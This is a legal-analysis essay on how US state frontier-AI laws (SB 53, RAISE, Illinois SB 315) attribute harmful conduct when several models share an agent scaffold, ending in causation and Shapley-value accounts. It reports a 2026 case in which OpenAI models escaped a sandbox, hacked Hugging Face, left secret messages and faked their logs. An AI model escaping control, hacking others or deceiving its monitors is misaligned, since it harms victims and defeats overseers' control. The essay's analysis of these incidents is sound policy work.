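# Attributing harmful AI conduct to one model when several models were involved

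## What the state laws ask about a model's conduct

Under laws in California, New York and Illinois, an AI company may have to decide within days whether one of its models, acting without meaningful human supervision, carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder or theft if a person had done it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. All three are mostly disclosure laws and apply to companies that train the largest models. The largest of these companies must publish how they manage extreme risks. Both they and smaller developers that train models of the same class must report certain serious events to the state.

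The wording presupposes that someone can identify a model and describe what it did. That is usually easy when one chatbot is answering one person. It was much harder in the incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, where hundreds of running copies of several models had worked towards the same end.

### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output. It does nothing else on its own. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the result goes back to the model as input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. A scaffold can use several models, for instance by sending hard steps to a large model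 and routine ones to a small model. Many agents can also run on the same model at once, each with its own instructions and history, so "the model did it" may refer to a set of weights or to one run.

The developer is whoever trained the model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user gives it a task. These are often different parties, but one company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did in the case that has dominated discussion of these laws. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the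 internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had reasoned that the test answers might be there. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as among those involved, while Bloomberg reported that three models were involved.

SB 53 defines only some of the terms needed to describe these cases. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes the developer's later modifications, which causes difficulty when someone else modifies the model. A "frontier developer" is a person who trained such a model or started to. To "deploy" is to make the model available to a third party, so an internal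 test like OpenAI's is not deployment, though it is still development or use. The act mentions a "user" but doesn't define the word. It has no term for an agent or a scaffold; the closest is a passing reference to "other software".

### The definition of catastrophic risk

The act's provisions on a model's conduct all depend on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk of harm on a stated scale, to which a frontier developer would "materially contribute" by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident involving a frontier model doing one of three listed things.

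Under the main definition, the developer's activity (developing, storing, using or deploying the model) must contribute to the harm. Separately, a frontier model must be "doing" something on the definition's list. An official applying the definition therefore has to establish both, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, it might be clear that a company contributed to a disaster by leaving a model poorly secured, but unclear whether that model or a different one did the damage.

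The act does not define "materially contribute". "Contribute" allows for other causes, so a developer cannot avoid the definition just by showing that a careless deployer or a second model also helped cause the harm. "Materially" excludes trivial contributions. The act sets no percentage and does not require that the harm would not have happened without the developer, so two developers could both have contributed materially to the same deaths.

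An incident passes the threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Harm under one measure does not count toward the other, so an incident that injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

"Single incident" is harder to apply. Suppose agents running on one model break into sixty companies over a month and each company loses $20 million. The damage totals $1.2 billion, which passes the threshold if the break-ins count as one incident but not if they count as sixty. A common plan or technical cause would be a sensible reason to treat them as one, but the act contains no test for this. The omission matters more for agents than for human burglars because agents can strike many places at once and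 may coordinate loosely or not at all.

The listed behaviors are these:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in certain harmful conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of the frontier developer or user.

The clause on assistance with weapons presumes that the model is helping a human, so nobody has to show that the model acted alone. The clause on evading control does not require a crime. Only the autonomous-conduct clause requires a test of both what the model did and what people were failing to do at the time.

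The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Another exclusion, which bears on attribution, covers harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software", but only "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". If a frontier model drafts a plan of attack and a small model from another company turns the plan into commands, the harm is excluded only if the frontier model's part in it was immaterial. The main definition requires a material contribution from the developer's activity, while this exclusion depends on the contribution of the model itself. It seems natural to count a second model as "other software". The test would then apply to each frontier model separately, and more than one might have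 contributed materially. The act gives no method for ranking them or dividing the harm between them.

### Cyberattacks and crimes

The autonomous-conduct clause covers two categories of conduct, which require different evidence. Conduct counts if it "is either a cyberattack" or an act that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, if a human had done it.

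For a cyberattack, the act does not refer to a crime or imagine a human in the model's place, and it does not define the word. Taken at face value, the cyberattack half depends on what happened to the computers and whether anyone had authorized it. On this reading, an agent that breaks into a stranger's server because it mistakes the server for part of its test environment has still carried out a cyberattack. "Attack" in ordinary English arguably implies some aim, so a program that knocks out a server through a bug may not have attacked anything. Even so, that reading requires much less than criminal law does. At most, the agent's commands must have been directed at the intrusion, and a record of the commands will often show whether they were.

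The other half depends on mental state, because the crimes it names are partly defined by it. Murder requires malice, and theft requires an intent to deprive the owner. A traveler who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake has not committed theft. So if we put a human in the model's place, we also have to settle what this human knew and wanted. We might give the human the model's information and ask what a person who acted that way with it must have intended. Or we might look for something in the model that functions as intent. The act does not specify which approach to use, and the two can give different answers, for example when an agent moves money because it received a forged message that the account holder had agreed.

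The cyberattack half is therefore easier for an investigator to prove. Much of the extortion and theft that an agent could commit over a network would involve breaking into something first, and in those cases nobody has to prove intent.

Both halves require the conduct to have occurred with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The "no" governs the whole list, so any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the clause. The act does not specify whose oversight counts. A criminal who directs a model's every step seems to supply supervision, which would put that case outside the clause, though another law will certainly cover it. The condition also creates a slightly awkward incentive, because a developer that can show its staff were watching while its model attacked someone can argue that the clause does not apply.

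### From a future risk to a past event

So far the definition concerns risk, which lies in the future. A company can assess the risk that a model will one day carry out a cyberattack without attributing any particular act to it. The question about past conduct comes in through a second defined term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
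- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The entry on materialized risk applies the whole earlier definition of catastrophic risk to past events. More than 50 people must have died or been seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property must have been lost. The harm must have arisen from a single incident in which a frontier model did one of the listed things, and the developer's activity must have materially contributed to it. The risk must also have been foreseeable and material beforehand. Read literally, this last requirement oddly excludes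 a billion-dollar disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

A smaller harm probably does not qualify, because the act defines the risk by the large outcome, and it is hard to see how the risk has materialized if that outcome has not occurred. Someone might still argue that ten deaths "result from" the risk if the incident could easily have killed a hundred.

The loss-of-control entry has a far lower threshold, since one injured person is enough. The deception entry requires no injury or damage, only a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk. Neither entry mentions human oversight or a hypothetical crime. Both still apply only if a frontier model was out of control or deceived its developer, so an investigator who is unsure which model acted can face the same problem under each entry.

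### What turns on the answer

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue counting its affiliates, faces a civil penalty. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

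A company must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Because of the plural, if two of its own models acted together in a qualifying incident, the company has to report it regardless of which model did more. The company must still judge whether the incident qualifies, and the text on that question refers to "a frontier model" in the singular, which lawyers can read in more than one way when models share a task. If the models come from two companies, each company must still work out whether the incident pertains to one of its own models.

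The state's reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The required items do not include the model's name or version, the scaffold, or other models that took part, although a developer could hardly explain why the incident qualifies without mentioning some of these. The developer may amend the report when it learns more. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which developers and members of the public file reports, describes the submissions as confidential, and the act exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

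The act penalizes companies for breaking its rules, not for the harm their models cause. Violations include failing to report, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, and departing from the company's published safety framework. A company whose model caused $2 billion in damage would owe nothing under these provisions if it reported the damage on the fourteenth day and otherwise kept to the rules. The people who lost the $2 billion would receive nothing under these provisions either. They would have to seek compensation under other laws, and SB 53 leaves the rights and remedies in those laws intact.

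SB 53's whistleblower protections are the one part of the act that makes attribution easier. For these protections, the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model of any size. So an employee who thinks a model is dangerous does not have to know whether its training passed 10^26 operations before coming forward.

### New York and Illinois

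Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two. The official texts support this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, have the same thresholds, the same list of behaviors and the same exclusion for combinations with other software. The differences that affect attribution are mostly in the reporting rules.

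| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
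| Private lawsuits for violations | Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty | The act creates no private right to sue | The act creates no private right to sue |
| Express right to argue that someone else was responsible | No | Yes | No |

When the reporting period starts probably matters more than how long it lasts. In California, a developer can argue with some plausibility that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it knows that its own frontier model was involved. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough, so the 72 hours can run out before the forensic work is finished. The Hugging Face case shows how far apart the two starting points can be. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If the harm had been large enough to qualify, lawyers would have argued about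 when during those days OpenAI had enough facts to start the reporting period.

New York's act also leaves a large developer free to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the alleged harm. The developer could blame a deployer, whoever wrote the scaffold, or another company's model. The provision preserves this argument but does not guarantee that it will succeed. It is also of limited use because the act penalizes things like failing to report, and showing that someone else caused most of the harm is no defense to that unless it shows that the developer's own contribution was immaterial. Developers in California and Illinois can presumably make the same showing without such a provision.

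New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident, which could include which models ran and in what scaffold. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Those audits test compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, which covers how a developer identifies and responds to incidents, but not with the separate section on reporting them. Unlike New York's law, the California and Illinois laws encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, which is useful when it is unclear whether the large model or a small one did the damage.

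The same wording can have different results in different states, because the autonomous-conduct clause lists crimes without citing a penal code, and the states define those crimes differently. In California, a failed attempt to injure someone can be assault, whereas basic assault in New York requires an actual injury. This difference will rarely decide a case, because the thresholds require so many casualties.

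### The clause in practice

No court decision or formal agency guidance interpreting the autonomous-conduct clause was known by early December 2026. The closest thing is testimony from Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, who told a California Assembly hearing on August 10 that the intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

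This view is surely right about catastrophic harm. No public account connects the intrusion with any death or injury, or with damage close to $1 billion, so nobody had to decide whether "a frontier model" had engaged in the conduct or how meaningful the human oversight was. The same holds for the later cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and for a May incident in which agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those either, and no known incident has reached the thresholds.

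The entry on deception concerns the use of deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's monitoring, and it does not require casualties. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by METR, a research nonprofit, found that agents in the OpenAI case left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like the conduct the entry describes. KQED gave as one reason OpenAI had no duty to report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation it was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception entry, and it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state might have had a different reason, such as that the episode did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but it is unclear from Snow's quoted words which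 element was missing.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Fortune (2026) reported in February on an earlier complaint under the act, in which a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards against rogue behavior that its own framework required. The complaint did not allege an incident. Since the summer, OpenAI and others have pressed for a wider reporting duty. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers the company's request that California strengthen the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), also concluded that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough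 information about serious incidents.

Meanwhile, prosecutors have turned to older laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI in August that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and directed it to preserve all its materials on the intrusion. They attributed the intrusion to "an OpenAI model or agent" (quoted in MLex, 2026), without identifying a particular one.

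## Which model "engaged in conduct" when several share a task

Suppose a retail company connects three frontier models, each from a different developer, in a scaffold that chases late payments. Planner P, from developer A, plans each step. Executor E, from developer B, turns the step into computer commands and issues them. Reviewer R, from developer C, has to approve each step before E can issue the commands for it. One night, with nobody at the company watching, P selects breaking into the payment processor's systems as the quickest way to settle a disputed payment. E finds a way in, R approves every step, and the intrusion causes $1.3 billion in property damage.

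Much of the statutory test is easy to apply here. The damage passes the threshold. The conduct is a cyberattack, so nobody has to prove intent. R is a model, so its approval is not human oversight. The example also assumes that the risk was foreseeable. It includes only one break-in because the enacted laws count only a "single incident". A draft of California's SB 53 would also have counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to an August letter from the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group that opposed the bill.

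It is much harder to say which model was "engaging in" the cyberattack. It might be the model whose output carried out the act (E), the model that chose the plan (P), every frontier model that materially contributed, or only the system as a whole. Each reading has some support in the text but also has awkward consequences.

### The model that carried out the act

The definition covers an incident involving a frontier model "doing" something on its list, and E is the model that broke in. The drafting history supports this executor reading. The August draft of SB 53 covered the capability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted clause omits "assist in". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered a model "providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which fairly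 describes what a planner does. It also covered conduct that would amount to aiding and abetting a crime. SB 53 has neither phrase, though its clause on weapons does cover "assistance". The legislature seems to have wanted to count help with weapons but not help with cyberattacks.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the missing words, "assist in", would mostly have covered models that help human hackers. The August draft covered cyberattacks regardless of human involvement, whereas the enacted clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The legislature may have cut the words to exclude human misuse, without taking a view on models that help each other.

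It is also unclear what "carried out" means, because E only produces text and the scaffold runs it. Anyone who attributes the intrusion to E rather than to the scaffold needs a reason not to attribute it to P instead. The natural reason is that E wrote the command itself, and nothing was left to decide before it ran. But that depends on how the company set up the scaffold. If the scaffold held E's command until R approved it, the last model output before the intrusion would be R's approval.

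The worst result occurs when E is replaced with a model trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. No frontier model then carried out the act, so the clause does not apply, even if P found the security flaw and supplied the commands almost word for word. A company could cause this unintentionally, since engineers commonly give routine steps to small, cheap models. One defense of the executor reading is that the legislature knew it was leaving smaller models out. It acknowledged in its findings that they may come to pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". But it was probably thinking of small models acting alone, not of a small model carrying out a large one's instructions.

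### The model that chose the plan

The planner reading relies on the word "conduct". The clause compares the model with a human murderer, extortionist or thief, and most people would say that someone who plans a theft and sends another person to do it has engaged in theft. "Engaging in" is also looser than "committing", and the clause uses "committed" only for the imaginary human. The condition about oversight also supports this reading, because the decision to break in most needed supervision, and P made that decision.

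Plans vary widely in detail, however. If P had written only "get the settlement records from the processor", and E had chosen to break in instead of asking for them, then under the planner reading P would have engaged in a cyberattack that was not in P's output, and E would not have. A person may also write the plan. If an employee wrote it on Friday and went home for the weekend, no model would have engaged in the conduct under this reading, even though the models ran unsupervised for two days.

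One fix is to define "the plan" as the choice to break in, wherever in the scaffold it was made. This is more sensible, but it gives the model labeled "planner" no special status. An investigator has to find the output in which the choice first appeared, and may find that one model supplied the target and another the method, with neither having all the information the other had.

### Every model that materially contributed

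Under the contributor reading, the cyberattack would be attributable to P, E and probably R. The test, material contribution, comes from other parts of the definition. This reading also suits the purpose of a reporting law. According to SB 53's findings, timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", and three overlapping reports would serve that purpose better than none.

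R is the hard case because it only failed to object. If approving a step counts as engaging in a cyberattack, a model sold for catching attacks has engaged in every large attack it reviews and misses. This might discourage developers from supplying reviewers, which would be a bad outcome for a safety law. The same reading could also cover a model that translated the processor's technical manual for P, if the translation mattered enough to the attack.

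Counting contribution as "doing" also strains the wording, since it is hard to see why the drafters would then have used one word for the developer's activity and another for the model's. The Business Software Alliance objected that "materially contribute" was "overly broad and may be indeterminable". It did not discuss cases involving several models in its letter, but the objection is stronger when three models share the work and someone has to estimate what each one added.

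### Only the system

On the system reading, no single model did enough to have engaged in the conduct. P could not issue a command, E did not choose the target, and R did neither. The best textual support for this reading is the definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The assembled scaffold fits this description better than P does. But nobody trained the scaffold as a whole with 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model, and the clause is not met.

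New York's legislative history adds a little support. The original RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a model as "an information system or component of an information system". The amended law uses California's definition, which does not mention components, so a lawyer could argue that a component no longer counts as a model.

It would be a poor argument. California's phrase about a machine-based system comes from SB 1047, where it defined "artificial intelligence" in general. SB 53 reuses it to define a model, which is probably why it seems to describe a whole product. The rest of the act treats a frontier model as something with trained weights that a developer can make available for "combination with other software". Those words would make little sense if a model stopped being a frontier model once someone combined it with other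 software.

The result would also be absurd, because no developer would have to report the $1.3 billion loss, and a company could take a product outside the clause by adding a second model. SB 1047 addressed this with a category that SB 53 lacks, the "covered model derivative", which included a copy of a model combined with other software. The scaffold would have counted as involving derivatives of P, E and R.

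### Who would have to report

A developer may have to report a cyberattack even if its own model did not engage in it, contrary to the assumption made so far. The definition refers to "a frontier model" twice, first for the model whose development or deployment contributed to the harm and then for the model that engaged in the listed conduct, but it does not state that the two must be the same model.

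Developer A's case meets every element, even though P itself attacked nothing. A's deployment of P materially contributed to $1.3 billion in damage, and that damage arose from a single incident involving a frontier model, E, that was engaging in a cyberattack. The incident also seems to be one "pertaining to" P, as the reporting duty requires.

The drafting supports this reading. The drafters wrote "the frontier model" when they meant a model they had already mentioned, as in the exclusion for other software. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill also distinguished the model that caused or enabled the harm from "an artificial intelligence model" that engaged in the conduct. The word "involving" fits too, because it makes the listed behavior a feature of the incident without tying it to a particular developer. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes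 that New York's amendment revised the language to specify harm from "a single incident involving a frontier model".

On the other hand, a large developer's safety framework must address whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which suggests a model that is dangerous because of what it can do itself. The drafters may also have meant to merge the two roles when they replaced "an artificial intelligence model" with "a frontier model". The wording still favors keeping the roles separate, though a court could reasonably disagree.

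The table shows who reports in each case. R's approval is assumed to have been a material contribution, because a refusal would have stopped the attack. The last column also covers cases where the acting model is another developer's.

| Reading | Model that engaged in the cyberattack | Who reports if it must be the developer's own model | Who reports if it can be another developer's model | Who reports if E is below the compute threshold |
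|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | E | B | A, B and C | Nobody |
| Planner | P | A | A, B and C | A and C |
| Contributor | P, E and R | A, B and C | A, B and C | A and C |
| System | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

If the acting model can be another developer's and all three models are frontier models, the same developers have to report under the executor, planner and contributor readings. The choice of reading matters when E is too small to be a frontier model. Under the executor reading, nobody then has to report, because no frontier model did anything on the list.

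The retail company does not appear in the table. *More on SB 53*, a 2025 essay in Neil Chilson's newsletter about a late draft of the bill, pointed out that the bill's duties do not apply to a company that only uses someone else's model, even a large one. The retailer is probably the only party with a full record of what all three models did. A may have seen only a series of requests to P. The retailer or the payment processor could tell the state what happened, as any member of the public can, but neither has to.

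### Whether "a frontier model" can mean several

All three states have a general rule that lets singular words cover the plural. California's is in the Business and Professions Code, which also contains SB 53. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) quotes it as "The singular number includes the plural, and the plural the singular". The New York State Senate's *Number, singular and plural* (2014) gives the equivalent rule from New York's General Construction Law.

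Illinois law is more cautious. The Illinois General Assembly's version provides that singular words "may extend and be applied to several persons or things". According to Justia's *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2023), the state's rules of construction also do not apply when they conflict with the legislature's manifest intent or the context. In an old workers' compensation case from the Caselaw Access Project, one side argued that "one child" should mean "children", and the Illinois court tied such plural readings to the legislature's "evident purpose".

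Under these rules, the phrase "a frontier model" probably does not prevent the clause from applying when three models were involved. The drafters wrote "single" before "incident" but only "a" before "frontier model", which suggests that they did not mean to require exactly one model.

But the rules do not settle which models engaged in the conduct, because plural statements come in two kinds. "The students wore hats" means that each student wore one. "The students lifted the piano" means that they lifted it together, and perhaps none of them could have done it alone. If we read "frontier models engaging in a cyberattack" the first way, each model must have engaged in a cyberattack itself, and we still have to choose between P and E. If we read it the second way, P, E and R can have engaged together in an attack that none of them carried out alone.

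The piano version describes the example more naturally, and it supports the contributor reading better than the words "materially contribute" do. It also addresses the system reading's objection that no single model did enough. But it doesn't settle which models belong to the group. R might be one of the lifters, or it might be more like someone who held the door.

### Whether a second model is "other software"

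That leaves SB 53's exclusion for some harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software". SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for "other software, including other models", so E clearly counted as other software in relation to P. This is less clear under SB 53, which omits "including other models".

The drafters were probably shortening the text rather than excluding models from "other software." "Including" usually introduces examples of what a term already covers, so the older wording suggests that its drafters already thought of models as software. The word "other" in SB 53 also implies that the frontier model is itself software, and if P is software, so is E.

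In the example, A will probably lose whether or not E and R are other software, because P's plan was the reason for the attack. If they are other software, A can use the exclusion only by showing that P's contribution was immaterial. If they are not, A cannot use the exclusion, but it can make much the same argument about its own activity under the main definition.

Excluding models that did not materially contribute does not establish the contributor reading, because it does not imply that every model that did contribute is included. An exclusion only removes cases, and those that remain must still satisfy the main definition, including the requirement that a frontier model did something on the list.

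A second change from SB 1047 may matter more. The older exclusion depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's "ability" to cause the harm, while SB 53's depends on whether it contributed to the harm itself. This makes little difference for P but could decide the matter for R. R gave E no skill or information, so under SB 1047 developer C could have argued that R added nothing to E's ability, although B might have replied that E could not act without approval. Under SB 53, C's argument is not enough, because the attack would have stopped if R had refused.

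### The causal test in New York's original bill

New York's original bill was stricter on causation. A developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a "substantial factor", the human's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be one that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced. The version first introduced in the New York State Senate had been easier to satisfy, requiring only that the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" for the human to inflict.

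The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" as RAISE's general standard and contrasts them with SB 53's broader one. But the RAISE bill applied those conditions only when a human came between the developer and the harm. In the example, E came between P and the harm and is not human, so the stricter conditions would not have protected A.

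Suppose a court had extended them to intervening models anyway. P's plan was plainly a substantial factor in the break-in. But the bill measured probability from the developer's activities, and A's relevant activity was releasing a general-purpose planner. A break-in at a payment processor is hardly a probable consequence of that. It looks probable only if we start from the plan, since E's job was to carry out whatever P proposed. A would therefore have had a serious defense. B's would have been weaker, because no other actor came between E's commands and the damage. A "probable consequence" test for models would thus have tended to shift responsibility towards the model that acted last.

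The amended law contains none of this. It requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, and a risk can be both without being probable, so A would find it much harder to avoid responsibility by pointing to E.

### What commentators have written

No known legal commentary takes a position on these questions. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine restate the definition without considering a case in which several models share a task. Davis Polk (2026) summarizes the final RAISE Act in language close to the original bill's, describing harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's activity through, among other things, conduct "by an AI model". An attack carried out by a small E could count under that wording, but the enacted text requires a frontier model to have engaged in the conduct. A compliance officer who relied on the summary might report an incident that the act, on the executor reading,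 does not cover.

That would be the safer mistake, since the developer could amend its confidential report later. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for a failure to report. A, B and C might still hesitate to put anything in writing, because the payment processor will be looking for someone to sue.

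## Measuring each model's contribution inside a scaffold

Under the contributor reading, and under SB 53's exclusion for combinations with other software, a developer's duty to report can depend on how much its model added to the harm. This is partly a factual question, which the retailer in the example could investigate by rerunning the night's work in a simulation with one of the three models swapped out and counting how often the break-in still happens. The conclusion an investigator can draw about P, E or R from that count depends on which account of causation they apply, and the best-known accounts disagree in some cases where several models share the work.

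### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. P, E and R all seem to pass. Without P's plan nobody would have tried the payment processor's systems, without E's commands nobody would have got in, and a refusal from R would have stopped E.

Suppose the retailer sends each approved step to two executors, E and F, so that a fault in one doesn't hold up the work. F comes from a fourth developer, D. E and F each issue commands that would be enough on their own to break in, and the commands arrive together. If either executor were removed, the other would still have broken in, so under the but-for test neither caused the break-in. B and D can each correctly point out that the harm would have been the same without its own model.

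This happens only because E and F are different models. If both executors had run on E, removing E would have removed both sets of commands, so E would have been a but-for cause even though neither individual run was. For a statute that refers to "a frontier model", it seems right to remove the model rather than a single run.

The test also fails when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so she fails the test. E would fail it for the same reason if its command arrived one second before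 F's.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the but-for idea but allowed it to be applied under altered circumstances. Their subject is "actual" causation, meaning the cause of a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as that smoking causes cancer. The investigator first lists the relevant facts and writes down how each depends on the others. In the original version of the definition, an event is then a cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

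1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. We can change some of the other facts so that the harm depends on the event. Under that change, removing the event prevents the harm. Restoring the event brings the harm back, even if we hold any of the facts we left alone at their actual values.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. "E's command and a spelling mistake in E's log" is not a cause if the command is enough.

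When E and F break in together, each is a cause, because the harm would depend on either one if the other had sent nothing. When E gets in first, E is still a cause, but F is not. If E had sent nothing, F's command would have broken in. But F's command did not get in that night, and if we hold that fact fixed while imagining that E sent nothing, there is no break-in with or without F. So F fails the second condition.

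The result for F holds only if the investigator's description of the events includes whose command arrived first. If the description says only that both executors issued commands, E and F both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept this, noting that a causal claim is always relative to a description of the situation and that two closely related descriptions can give opposite answers. In a scaffold, the description is limited by the logs, so if nobody recorded which command arrived first, the investigator can't use the definition to single out E.

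Halpern's modified definition is stricter because it lets us hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under this definition, when E and F break in together, neither is a cause on its own; the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". The definition therefore distinguishes cases where either event would have been enough from cases where both were necessary, which Halpern considers arguably an advantage. A lawyer might find it less helpful, because SB 53 gives no guidance on how to treat a model that is part of a cause.

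### Degree of responsibility

These tests all give a yes-or-no answer, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 for an event that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for one that is, where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the harm depended on the event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1, because changing it alone changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

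When E and F break in together, k is 1 for each, so each has a degree of 1/2. With ten redundant executors, each would have a degree of 1/10. The original example has no redundancy, so P, E and R each have a degree of 1.

The degrees need not add up to 1, as those three 1s show, so we can't read them as shares of the damage. They also depend at least as much on how much backup there was as on what the model did. E's degree falls from 1 to 1/2 when the retailer adds a second reckless executor, even though E behaves exactly as before. That would be a strange reason to treat developer B more leniently.

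The degree can also depend on which hypothetical situations we consider. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree is 1 if we include the situation where Billy throws and misses. Chockler and Halpern note that including it seems unreasonable if his aim is perfect. If we exclude it, her degree drops to 1/2.

They also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the actor thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator could do a similar calculation when the logs have gaps. If there is a 70% chance that E's command came first and a 30% chance that F's did, E's expected degree of responsibility is 0.7, provided that whichever came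 first counts as fully responsible. They deliberately left intentions out of both measures.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the degree of responsibility ignores how many ways an actor could have mattered. In its example, players 1 and 3 form a responsible group, and so do players 2 and 3. When the example is translated into the setting used for the degree of responsibility, each player's degree is 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead, which gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the other two players 1/6 each.

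### Shapley shares for P, E and R

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors that produced it together. If the contributors joined one at a time, each would change the total by some amount. A contributor's share is the average of that change over every possible order of joining.

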